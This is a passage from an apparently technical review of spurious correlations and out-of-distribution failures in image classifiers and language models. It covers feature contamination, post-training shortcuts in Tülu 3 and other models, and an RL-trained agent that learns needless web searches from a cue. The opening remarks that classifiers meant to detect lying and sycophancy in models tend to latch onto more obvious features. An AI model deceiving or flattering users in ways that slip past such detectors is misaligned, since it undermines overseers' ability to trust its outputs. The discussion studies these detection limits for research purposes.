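where $D(A,B)$ measures how strongly the classifier sides with $A$ when the two features conflict. Strengths calculated without a given pair predicted the winner of that pair 92.4% of the time. The figure was 96.5% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Language is one of the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy are among the weakest. A classifier intended to detect lying is therefore likely to learn something else if the training examples of lies also differ from the honest ones in some more obvious way.

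However, a feature's strength depends on more than the text. Strengths measured with fine-tuning and with probes were only weakly correlated. With the passages and labels unchanged, adding an instruction that named the intended feature usually moved the fine-tuned classifier toward that feature but barely affected the probes. For some pairs of features, the one the classifier learned also depended on which values occurred together. A classifier trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained on confident, sad texts and hedged, happy ones learned confidence. An AI system carried out most of these experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

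### Learning features that carry no information

All the failures in this section so far involved a feature that predicted the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that a network can fail when the feature that changes carries no information about the label. In their model, each input is a sum of many features $m_j$:

$$x = \sum_{core} y\,z_j\,m_j + \sum_{background} z_j\,m_j.$$

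The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and in training each strength $z_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label reverses the direction of the core features but doesn't affect the background. In the test, the core features behave as before, while the background strengths fall between −1 and 0. The core features determine the label and lie in separate directions from the background, so a classifier could ignore the background.

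The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on otherwise. Consider a neuron whose output counts as evidence for a cow. Training changes the neuron's weights only on inputs that activate it. Cow photographs push it to respond more to whatever they contain, and camel photographs push it to respond less. If $\bar z$ is the average strength of a background feature, the net push towards that feature is proportional to

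$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar z\,(a_{cow} - a_{camel}),$$

where $a_{cow}$ and $a_{camel}$ are the shares of cow and camel photographs that activate the neuron.

At the start, the neuron responds to about half the cows and half the camels, and the two pushes cancel. As it learns the core features, it comes to respond to nearly all cows and almost no camels. With $\bar z = 0.5$, the expression rises from 0 to 0.25. The neuron then learns the background too, because the background is present whenever the neuron is active. Neurons that detect camels do the same. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that linear networks avoid this problem, because every neuron passes on its input whatever the sign, so the pushes from the two classes continue to cancel.

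If the core features contribute 1.0 to a cow neuron's input and the background contributes 0.8, the total is 1.8. Reversing the background in the test lowers the total to 0.2. If the background instead contributes −1.2, the total is negative, so the neuron outputs zero and the evidence from the core features is lost. The theorem shows that the loss approaches zero on the training distribution but remains large on the shifted test. This is a diversity shift because the test contains background strengths that never occurred in training.

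Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also argue that feature contamination matters in practice. They took CLIP and other large pretrained image models that perform well on unfamiliar images. For each one, they trained a new network of the same design to reproduce the original's internal representation of every training image. The new networks were about as accurate as the originals on in-distribution images. But on variants of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the average gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals, and they did worse on wildlife photographs and on a dataset that mixes artistic styles.

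Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this gap, because any such correlation in the original network's representation should affect both networks alike. They overlook that the new network can also pick up correlations from the images used to train it. If most of the cows in those images stand on grass, then grass predicts the part of the representation that encodes cows, and the new network can learn to use grass even if the original did not. The experiment shows that good representations are hard to copy, but not that feature contamination is the reason.

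Their other evidence is more direct but mostly qualitative. They added red borders to CIFAR-10 images, with the colour unrelated to the label, and a standard network's learned features showed clear colour differences. When they changed only the style of images, heat maps showed that the network gave less weight to the main object. They conjecture that pretraining on diverse data helps because it makes networks represent unrelated features more linearly, so that the features interfere less.

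Benchmark averages may hide failures caused by spurious correlations. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, which many researchers take as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that this pattern often comes from averaging over very different test examples and breaks down in coherent subsets of widely used benchmarks. The comparison with CLIP also uses averages over whole benchmarks, so it could have missed failures of this kind.

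### Cats, dogs and a hidden correlation

Nagarajan and colleagues found what at first seems to be another failure without a spurious correlation. They trained a ResNet to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs they had tinted. Most were bluish and a minority greenish, but the tint was unrelated to the animal. When they made every test photograph greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20 points.

They explain that the data still contained a correlation, though not one a person would see. It was between the label and a particular component of the difference between two colour channels. A simplified example with one number per channel shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and suppose the tints produce these values:

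| Photograph | Blue channel | Green channel | Sum | Difference (blue − green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluish | $s$ | $0.2s$ | $1.2s$ | $0.8s$ |
| Greenish | $0.2s$ | $s$ | $1.2s$ | $-0.8s$ |

The animal can always be identified from the sum. It can also be identified from the difference, but the sign is reversed in greenish photographs. If 90% of the photographs are bluish, the difference matches the label 90% of the time, just as grass matched "cow". The bluish photographs are then a majority group and the greenish ones a minority group, even though the tint alone gives no information about the animal. A network that relies partly on the difference will do worse when every photograph is greenish.

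The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model can fail without skewed data. It is better evidence that checking whether an obvious feature correlates with the label is not enough to rule out skew, because the relevant feature may be a combination of measurements that nobody thought to check.

A related experiment is harder to explain by a correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter in the test. Every training image had the line, so its presence could not have predicted the class. The ResNet's accuracy still fell by at least 27 points. The researchers attribute the drop to the line and the object sharing pixels, which breaks one of their five conditions for an easy task. A classifier that uses those pixels to recognise the object will also be affected by the line. If it gives a pixel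 a weight of 2, for instance, raising that pixel's brightness by 0.3 changes its output by 0.6, even if the object is the same.

### A variable that never changes

The brighter line was outside the range of the training data. A small logical task shows more precisely what such missing coverage does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be +1 or −1, and let the label be their product, $x_1x_2$. Suppose $x_2$ is +1 in every training example, while $x_1$ takes each value equally often. The label then always equals $x_1$, and every rule of the form

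$$f(x) = x_1 + (1 - x_2)(a + c\,x_1)$$

fits the training data perfectly, because the second term is zero whenever $x_2 = 1$. The correct rule has $a = 0$ and $c = -1$. The simplest rule has $a = c = 0$, which leaves $f(x) = x_1$. On every input with $x_2 = -1$, the correct label is $-x_1$, so the simplest rule is always wrong there.

Gradient descent finds this rule in a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ with squared loss and all weights starting at zero. Since $x_2$ is always 1, the gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to the model's average error. The values of $x_1$ are balanced, so the average error starts at zero and stays there as $w_1$ grows, which leaves $w_2$ at zero. Experiments suggest that transformers and other networks similarly tend to learn formulas that multiply fewer inputs together.

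How much this lowers accuracy depends on the task. A model that ignores the frozen variable is wrong on an unseen input whenever flipping that variable would change the label. Flipping it always changes the product, so accuracy on inputs with $x_2 = -1$ is 0%. If the label is instead a majority vote among three inputs, flipping one changes the label only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. Freezing one vote at +1 would then give 50% accuracy on the unseen inputs.

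It is unclear whether the failure on $x_1x_2$ comes from spurious structure or absent evidence. Nothing in training was misleading about $x_2$, which was constant and so could not correlate with the label. The test introduces a new value of $x_2$. But $x_1$ agreed with the label in every training example and disagrees with it in every example where $x_2 = -1$, so by the usual definition it is a spurious feature, with a skew of 1 and an empty minority group.

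The two measures of Ye, Li and colleagues give equally divided answers. Applied to $x_2$, a test containing only $x_2 = -1$ has a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0. Applied to $x_1$, it has a diversity shift of 0 and a correlation shift of 1. (Strictly, the measures are for features that do not cause the label, and here both inputs do.)

"Absent evidence" is the more useful description. Grass is not part of the correct rule for recognising cows, but $x_1$ is one of the two factors in the correct rule here. No training example has $x_2 = -1$, so the data cannot distinguish $x_1$ from $x_1x_2$. If there were even a few such examples, giving them more weight could help the model learn the product. Since there are none, the engineer must collect new examples or build in knowledge of the task. Logic puzzles deeper than any in the training set pose the same difficulty.

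Missing variety can also create a more familiar kind of shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that must copy a token, a unit of text such as a word. When a trigger token appears for the second time, the network must output the token that followed it the first time. If the two triggers were always ten tokens apart, for example, copying from a fixed position would work as well as looking for the earlier trigger. The paper proves that the network learns the general rule when the distances vary enough, but relies on position and fails out of distribution when they vary too little. The proof also covers unlimited training data, so more examples with the same narrow range of distances would not solve the problem.

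### How much counts as spurious structure?

Whether a model can fail without skewed data therefore depends on which features count. The table compares the feature that changed in each test with other features that could have misled the model.

| Case | What changes in the test | Does it predict the label in training? | What else could mislead the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | Tint | No | A difference between colour channels |
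| Frozen variable | $x_2$ | No, it is constant | $x_1$ |
| Feature contamination | Strength of the background | No | Only mixtures of core and background features |
| Brighter line | Brightness of the line | No, the line is in every image | Pixels that mix the line with the object |

If spurious structure exists only when the feature that changes itself predicts the label in training, all four cases are failures without spurious structure. Under a broader definition that includes any feature a researcher could identify from the data before training, even an unintuitive one, the cats-and-dogs experiment and the frozen variable count as spurious structure.

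Feature contamination and the brighter line would count only if the definition of a spurious feature also included arbitrary mixtures of core and irrelevant features. But a definition that broad would make every OOD failure spurious by definition and explain none of them. If a model succeeds in distribution and fails out of distribution, its output is itself a function of the input that predicts the label only in distribution, so the output would count as a spurious feature. Testing the claim requires specifying the spurious feature without reference to the trained model's errors. By that standard, skewed data are a common cause of OOD failure but not a necessary one.

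## Do the same failures appear in large language models?

A large language model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a large and varied collection. In post-training, developers adjust it with much smaller datasets made for particular purposes. They may use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce example answers, or reinforcement learning (RL), where the model writes its own answers and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely.

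The small transformers trained from scratch on logic puzzles learned from only one narrow dataset. A large model can often do a task before post-training begins, so a shortcut in the post-training data has to override an existing ability. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that this can happen because a curated dataset contains incidental patterns from how people collected it, and the model reproduces them on inputs unlike any in the dataset.

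### A few hundred examples in a large mixture

Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released all its post-training data, about 940,000 examples. In about 250 of these, the question assumes a false claim about an inventor, such as by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response rejects the claim. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that the model also denied true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The model could have answered all 250 or so training questions correctly either by checking the claim or by denying whatever the question assumed.

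They then trained models with different numbers of these examples. False denials became rarer when they removed rejections of false claims or added correct answers about true claims, which is good evidence that the pattern caused the failure. In another test, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. The results for Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, barely changed, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder.

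Commercial models have similar quirks. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" but in no trials of "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues also found misplaced refusals, corrections or computer code in versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. They could not inspect these models' training data, so they could only infer the cause from Tülu 3. Their search program looks for prompts that cause failures, so its success rate does not indicate how often ordinary users would see one.

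### Planting a pattern in post-training data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. Using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, they compared SFT with two methods that also learn from bad answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses answers marked individually as good or bad.

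The tasks were school mathematics, questions about a document, and writing under constraints. Some patterns added an irrelevant feature, such as a date, to every good answer, while others restricted the good answers to a narrow range. The table shows the three models' average accuracy (%) on a broader test as the planted share rose from 10% to 90%.

| Task | Pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
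|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics | Lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents | Contain a particular word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents | Contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents | Come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
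| Documents | Are always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing | Use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Accuracy fell by more than five points in only four of these 21 comparisons, and it rose in nine. (Two further writing tasks are uninformative because nearly all their scores were close to zero.) The largest fall came from training the model to reply "no answer". Using a larger model did not prevent this. The 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0% under SFT, the lowest score of the three.

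A likely reason for the difference is that some patterns are compatible with a correct answer. A model that has learned to include a date can still answer the question, but one that replies "no answer" cannot. The restricted mathematics problems still required proper working. One asks the model to find the usual solution and divide it by 20, which brings the result into range. Practising such problems could plausibly help on ordinary ones, although Shuieh and colleagues do not explain the ten-point gain under SFT. A model whose accuracy stayed stable may therefore still have used the pattern, with little harm to its results on this test.

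The study concludes that the preference methods are more robust in mathematics and SFT is better on documents. This comparison is hard to interpret because SFT made three passes through the data while the other methods made one, and its learning rate was four to seven times higher. At the 10% level, DPO scored between 30.5% and 31.1% on all four document datasets, which suggests that it had hardly changed the model, so its small drops may reflect how little it learned. The study also had no condition without planted patterns, so it cannot show how much damage the 10% level had already done.

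### Sentence form as a cue

Grammar can also be a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work. Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, facts about countries used the template "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]".

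In the test, a place and its country, for example, then appeared in the sentence form for genres. The table gives percent accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter model that had already received instruction training.

| Wording of the test sentence | Usual sentence form | Another fact type's form |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
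| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84 | 50 |

Shaib and colleagues summarise their result as a mean of 0.51 ± 0.06 but do not define the figure. It matches the average drop in accuracy with the training wording across six models, the basic and instruction-trained versions of each size. These models averaged about 93% with the usual form and 42% with another, a drop of 51 points. The drop was at least 54 points in both 13-billion-parameter models, so greater size did not remove it.

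The models clearly learned to associate sentence forms with types of fact, but they had little else to use, because the researchers deliberately wrote neutral sentences that do not specify which fact to give. When a model saw "Catalonia" in the form used for categories, it answered "province". This was marked wrong because the correct answer was set as "Spain", although nothing in the sentence indicated that the answer should be a country. In the cow photographs, a model could always have used the animal's shape instead of the background, but here the sentence form was almost the instruction itself. The 51-point drop therefore probably overstates how often grammar would override a clear question.

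They also tested models they had not trained. When judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with synonyms of its "in-domain" instructions and 48% with synonyms of the others, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. However, they defined the in-domain instructions as those with which the model had already answered correctly, and the others as those with which it had failed. A near-copy of an instruction that failed will probably fail too, whatever the reason, so part of this gap comes from how they selected the instructions.

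### Shortcuts under reinforcement learning

RL rewards a model for its results, so it can reward a shortcut that produces correct results, even though it supplies no example answers whose patterns the model could imitate.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, studied theory-of-mind questions, which ask what characters in a story believe. A hard one might ask where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules for answering such questions, tested the rules, and also checked for giveaways in the wording. Four of eight popular datasets had serious shortcuts. In one of them, Hi-ToM, always answering with the object's location when the first-named character left scores 95%.

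They trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM, another of the four, and tested them on both datasets. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM, 3B model | ExploreToM, 7B model | Hi-ToM, 3B model | Hi-ToM, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 62.0 | 38.5 | 43.6 |
| SFT | 96.4 | 95.8 | 32.5 | 34.2 |
| RL with written reasoning | 93.2 | 94.3 | 31.3 | 35.3 |
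| RL without written reasoning | 95.8 | 96.1 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

Training raised accuracy on ExploreToM above 93% in every case but lowered scores on Hi-ToM by six to ten points. SFT and RL gave almost the same results, which suggests that the problem lay in the data. However, Hi-ToM has its own shortcut, which makes it an imperfect test of reasoning. The models' low scores show that they had learned neither proper belief tracking nor Hi-ToM's rule. Some of the drop could also be a normal effect of specialising in one dataset. However, Zhong and colleagues report that the gains from RL with written reasoning carried over to other datasets when the training data had no detected shortcuts.

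### An agent that searches for no reason

A shortcut can also affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B as an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is useful. In one run, every factual question began with a meaningless tag resembling a web-index entry, and none of the mathematics problems had the tag.

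The researchers then added the tag to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The agent searched on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 points. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only final answers would hardly have revealed the change. Another cue, an instruction to put the answer between special markers, raised needless searching by only 9.5 points but was associated with a 12-point drop in accuracy.

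Adding a code-related cue to every mathematics problem created an equally strong correlation, but the agent did not learn to run needless code. Its needless code use on factual questions rose by at most 5.2 points, about the same as in agents trained without the cue. The researchers offer two reasons and tried to tell them apart by swapping the cues.

| Questions that carried the cue in training | Cue suggesting search | Cue suggesting code |
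|---|---|---|
| Factual (agent improved) | Up to 39.2 points more searching | Up to 3.5 points more searching |
| Mathematical (agent did not improve) | Up to 2.2 points more use of Python | Up to 5.2 points more use of Python |

One reason is that the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. This fits the training method, in which the agent makes eight attempts at each question and the actions in the more successful attempts become more likely. If attempts with a search succeed more often, training makes the agent more likely to search when the cue is present. If running Python doesn't improve the results, training does little to link it to the cue.

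The other reason is what the cue's words mean. A cue that suggested code had little effect even on the factual questions, where the agent had learned to search. Pretraining had presumably already linked words such as "web index" to searching, and RL strengthened that link.

These explanations are plausible but incomplete. Search was the only tool the agents used competently, and Yang and colleagues never tested an agent that had learned to use Python well. They also ran each condition only once. In another experiment, they varied how strongly the answer-marker cue correlated with factual questions. On harder mathematics problems, needless searching rose by 21.7 points when all the training questions with the cue were factual and by 11.7 points when 80% were, but it did not rise when 70% were. With single runs, this is only weak evidence of a threshold. Penalizing searches that another language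 model judged unnecessary almost completely removed the effect.

### Does one robustness test predict another?

Researchers often call a model robust because it does well on one OOD test. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) examined whether such a result carries over to other tests in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. Their task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. They fine-tuned models on 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets.

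No model did well on every test set. After training on SNLI, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI and would have looked robust if that had been the only test. But it scored 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%.

Scores on different tests can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each OOD score from the ID score at the same point in training. If $s_d$ is the accuracy on test $d$ and $f_d(s_{ID})$ is the prediction, they calculated

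$$e_d = s_d - f_d(s_{ID}), \qquad \rho_{1,2} = \mathrm{corr}(e_1, e_2).$$

A positive $\rho$ means that when a model does better than expected on one test, it tends to do better than expected on the other. For models trained on MNLI, the correlation between PAWS and another test, RTE, differed in sign between models, at 0.56 for SmolLM 3B, −0.99 for OLMo2 7B and 0.29 for OLMo2 32B.

The exact values are uncertain because they come from three runs per model, and successive points in a run resemble each other, which can make a chance correlation look strong. Some models were also poor at the task. OLMo2 13B reached only 61.2% on MNLI after training on it. The practical conclusion depends less on these details. A good OOD score is evidence that a model doesn't rely on the shortcuts that the particular test breaks, so a claim of robustness should name the tests used. It also needs tests that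 break different patterns, since a method that removes one cue can leave the model relying on another.

### Does pretraining remove the problem or move it?

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give a simple theoretical answer for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier has one weight each for the animal's shape, the background and snow, and no training photograph contains snow. The snow input is always zero, so training never changes its weight, which keeps its value from pretraining. Training on the photographs moves the other two weights to the same final values wherever they start. In general,

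$$\hat{w} = w_{data} + P_{\perp}\,w_{start},$$

where $w_{data}$ depends only on the fine-tuning data and $P_{\perp}$ keeps the part of the starting weights that those data never touch. Pretraining can therefore help with a cow on snow, but not with a reversal of grass and sand.

The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum and that training reaches it. Fine-tuning of language models is often too short to reach it, so pretraining may protect them more than the theorem implies. Still, image networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. Pretrained networks did better than their ID accuracy would suggest when the test images had an unfamiliar tint. They had almost no such advantage when a tint that had matched the label in training stopped doing so. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained network to recognise hair colour from 64 examples chosen to remove the bias, and it was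 more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA.

Evidence from language models also points to the fine-tuning stage. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) split the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning into components and discarded the weaker ones. On a dataset of online comments, this reduced the accuracy gap linked to the spurious feature by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They call the evidence preliminary, but it suggests that much of the shortcut lay in the weight changes from fine-tuning. Later training does not reliably remove such behaviours. Murray and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 weakened some and strengthened others, and that the behaviours persisted in models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

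Pretraining therefore mostly changes the problem rather than removing it. A pretrained model already has many useful abilities, but a small dataset can still teach it to use them at the wrong time. Associations learned in pretraining can also make the model more likely to rely on a particular cue, as in the search experiment. The experiments on dataset size address whether a larger pretraining corpus changes this.

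Recent models can also use familiar cues without fine-tuning on the task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models on NLI in November 2026, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. In MNLI, words such as "not" in the hypothesis often reveal the label. The researchers deleted all the nouns and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. With three possible labels, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% would leave about 65% of that advantage.

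The models might have remembered MNLI from pretraining, so the researchers also made 316 new sentence pairs. Some followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, the models kept 50–75% of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not", all seven models tested this way kept less of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. The models could therefore use the cues even in sentences they had never seen.

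The models did not depend on these cues, however. With the sentences intact, all eight scored 93–98% on the pairs without the cues, at most five points below their scores on the MNLI-style pairs. These pairs were fairly easy, and most had been checked by only one volunteer, but no model collapsed as BERT had on the logic puzzles. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, also differed from the rest on the older datasets. When the nouns were removed, it kept 43% of its advantage on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a dataset designed to contain fewer cues, while the other language models kept 36–70% and 14–29%. This is only one model, tested on 400 examples per dataset, so it is too early to say that reasoning models in general rely less on such cues.

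## What should a smaller dataset do to the failure, in theory?

Shrinking a dataset proportionally leaves the skew *p* unchanged, but the trained model may rely more or less on the background. The number of examples affects how hard the training set is to fit, how far its most unusual examples are from typical ones, and how many accidental patterns it contains. Theory for simple models covers all three effects, which can change reliance on the background in opposite directions.

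### The norm needed to fit the data

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the geometric skew gets stronger as the ratio $r = \|w_{min}\| / \|w_{all}\|$ falls, where $\|w_{min}\|$ is the norm needed to fit the minority group and $\|w_{all}\|$ is the norm needed to fit the whole training set. Dataset size affects the skew only through how the norm grows as points are added.

Suppose the norm depends only on the number of points and grows as a power of it, $n^a$. The minority group has $(1-p)n$ points, so

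$$r = \frac{((1-p)\,n)^a}{n^a} = (1-p)^a.$$

The size $n$ cancels, and proportional shrinking changes nothing. If the norm grows like $\ln n$ instead, then

$$r = \frac{\ln((1-p)\,n)}{\ln n},$$

which falls as the dataset shrinks, so the skew gets worse.

The skew can also weaken as the dataset shrinks. For example, a single core feature might follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred 4 units on the correct side of the boundary. The norm needed is 1 divided by the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. That distance is typically 0.28 with 10,000 examples, 0.91 with 1,000, 1.67 with 100 and 2.72 with 10, so the norm rises steeply at large dataset sizes. The table shows $r$ at *p* = 0.9 for the three kinds of growth.

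| Growth of the norm | *n* = 10,000 | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like $\sqrt{n}$ | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Like $\ln n$ | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| One normal feature | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

These figures are illustrative, not measured, and even in the logarithmic case they do not prove that a smaller dataset causes more reliance. The theorem's upper limit on the spurious weight, $1/r - 1$, rises from 0.33 to 1, but its lower limit is negative throughout, so the theorem allows more reliance without requiring it.

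Nagarajan and colleagues give no formula for the growth they observed. Their linear experiments used 50,000 random features and datasets of up to 6,400 digits. In deep networks, the pattern depended on the training procedure. The distance a ResNet's weights moved levelled off when the learning rate decayed during training, but kept growing when the rate was fixed. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found growth even without wrong labels, so label noise is not the only cause. These results don't show which row of the table real data resemble.

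*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* makes a more definite prediction, though for regression. The very wide network it analyses acts as if it had a penalty on large weights, whose strength is proportional to the number of input features divided by the number of examples. With 800 input features, 2,000 examples and a common type of neuron, the penalty is about 0.05, so halving the number of examples would double it to about 0.1. In simulated data, reliance on the spurious feature increased with the penalty up to a value of about 1. Shrinking the dataset should therefore increase reliance over a considerable range before reducing it.

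The statistical skew depends on *p* and training time, not directly on the dataset size *n*. But engineers often fix the number of passes through the data, so a dataset one hundredth the size also gets one hundredth of the training steps. In the four-point example at *p* = 0.9, cutting training time from 10,000 to 100 doubles the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight. A smaller dataset could therefore look more harmful only because the model trained for less time.

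### Larger groups contain more extreme examples

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) bases its theory on the unusual examples that may explain why the norm grows.

The argument starts with two classes of unequal size and a single feature. Values in the majority class scatter around $-\mu$ and those in the minority class around $+\mu$, with the same spread, so the fairest boundary is at 0. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the rightmost majority example and the leftmost minority example. The majority class has more chances to produce an outlier, so its outermost example reaches further towards the other class and pushes the boundary past 0, towards the minority class.

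Let $U(t)$ be the value that a random draw exceeds with probability $1/t$. The largest of $n$ draws is usually near $U(n)$. The majority then reaches $-\mu + U(n_{maj})$ and the minority reaches $\mu - U(n_{min})$, and the midpoint is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[U(n_{maj}) - U(n_{min})\big].$$

For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, this gives the following shifts.

| Majority examples | Minority examples | $U(n_{maj})$ | $U(n_{min})$ | Shift |
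|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.72 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.09 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0 |

Shrinking the dataset proportionally increases the shift by almost a third, while subsampling removes it on average. Either class can still by chance have the more extreme outlier, so with 100 examples in each class, the boundary typically lands about 0.3 to one side or the other. Adding data at the same skew reduces the shift slowly, and it is still 0.52 with a million majority examples and 10,000 minority examples.

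The effect of shrinking the dataset depends on how quickly extreme values become rare in the tails of the distribution. If the tails fall off exponentially, $U(t)$ grows like $\ln t$. When one class is a hundred times larger than the other, the shift is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 100$, or about 2.3, and shrinking both classes in proportion doesn't change it. With still heavier tails, which Chaudhuri and colleagues do not analyse, $U(t)$ can grow like a power of $t$, and shrinking then reduces the shift.

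Trimming the majority doesn't help if the data are bounded. Suppose the values in each class are spread evenly within half a unit of the class centre. Once both classes are reasonably large, both have examples close to the limit, and extra majority examples cannot go beyond it. With or without trimming, the boundary misses the midpoint between the classes by about $1/(2n_{min})$ on average, or 0.005 for 100 minority examples. Shrinking both classes proportionally until 10 minority examples remain raises the error to 0.05, so a smaller dataset still does some harm.

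### From unequal classes to unequal groups

In a spurious correlation, the classes are usually equal in size but the groups within them are not. Chaudhuri and colleagues centre each of the four groups at $\pm\mu$ on a core feature and $\pm\psi$ on a spurious feature. The group imbalance then tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. Tilting it to rely more on the spurious feature leaves the majority groups farther from the boundary and the minority groups closer to it.

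Minority examples limit this tilt only if they come close enough to the boundary to restrict the margin. Ignoring small corrections, this never happens when the majority's outliers are at least $2\psi$ further from their group centre than the minority's outliers are from theirs. In that case, the classifier converges to the one it would learn without the minority groups, and subsampling lowers the worst-group error. If the difference between these distances becomes negligible compared with $\psi$, as it does for bounded data in large samples, the classifier converges to one that uses only the core feature, even if the skew stays extreme.

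The size of the tilt also matters. In the paper's example with normal data, if each minority group has 100 examples and each majority group has 10,000, the condition holds only when the final spurious weight is less than about 12% of the core weight. The classifier ignores the minority groups during training but still relies mainly on the core feature.

A background with only two values connects this account to the norm account, and shows how they can seem to disagree. Let the core feature again be normal and centred 4 units on the correct side. The background adds $w_{sp}$ to the output for majority examples and subtracts it for minority ones. With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, the nearest ones lie 0.28 and 1.67 from the boundary, so the max-margin weights satisfy

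$$0.28\,w_{core} + w_{sp} = 1, \qquad 1.67\,w_{core} - w_{sp} = 1.$$

Solving these equations for each dataset gives the weights below. The last column is the error rate on new minority examples.

| Majority and minority examples | $w_{sp}$ | $w_{core}$ | $w_{sp}/w_{core}$ | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 100 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10% |
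| 100 and 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.003% |

Shrinking the dataset proportionally weakens the geometric skew here, since $r$ rises from 0.17 to 0.33, and the spurious weight falls. But the core weight falls by a larger proportion, so a misleading background now cancels 0.90 units of core evidence instead of 0.70, and the minority error doubles. A weaker geometric skew therefore doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. The ratios of spurious to core weight equal the boundary shifts for unequal classes, because the same outliers determine both.

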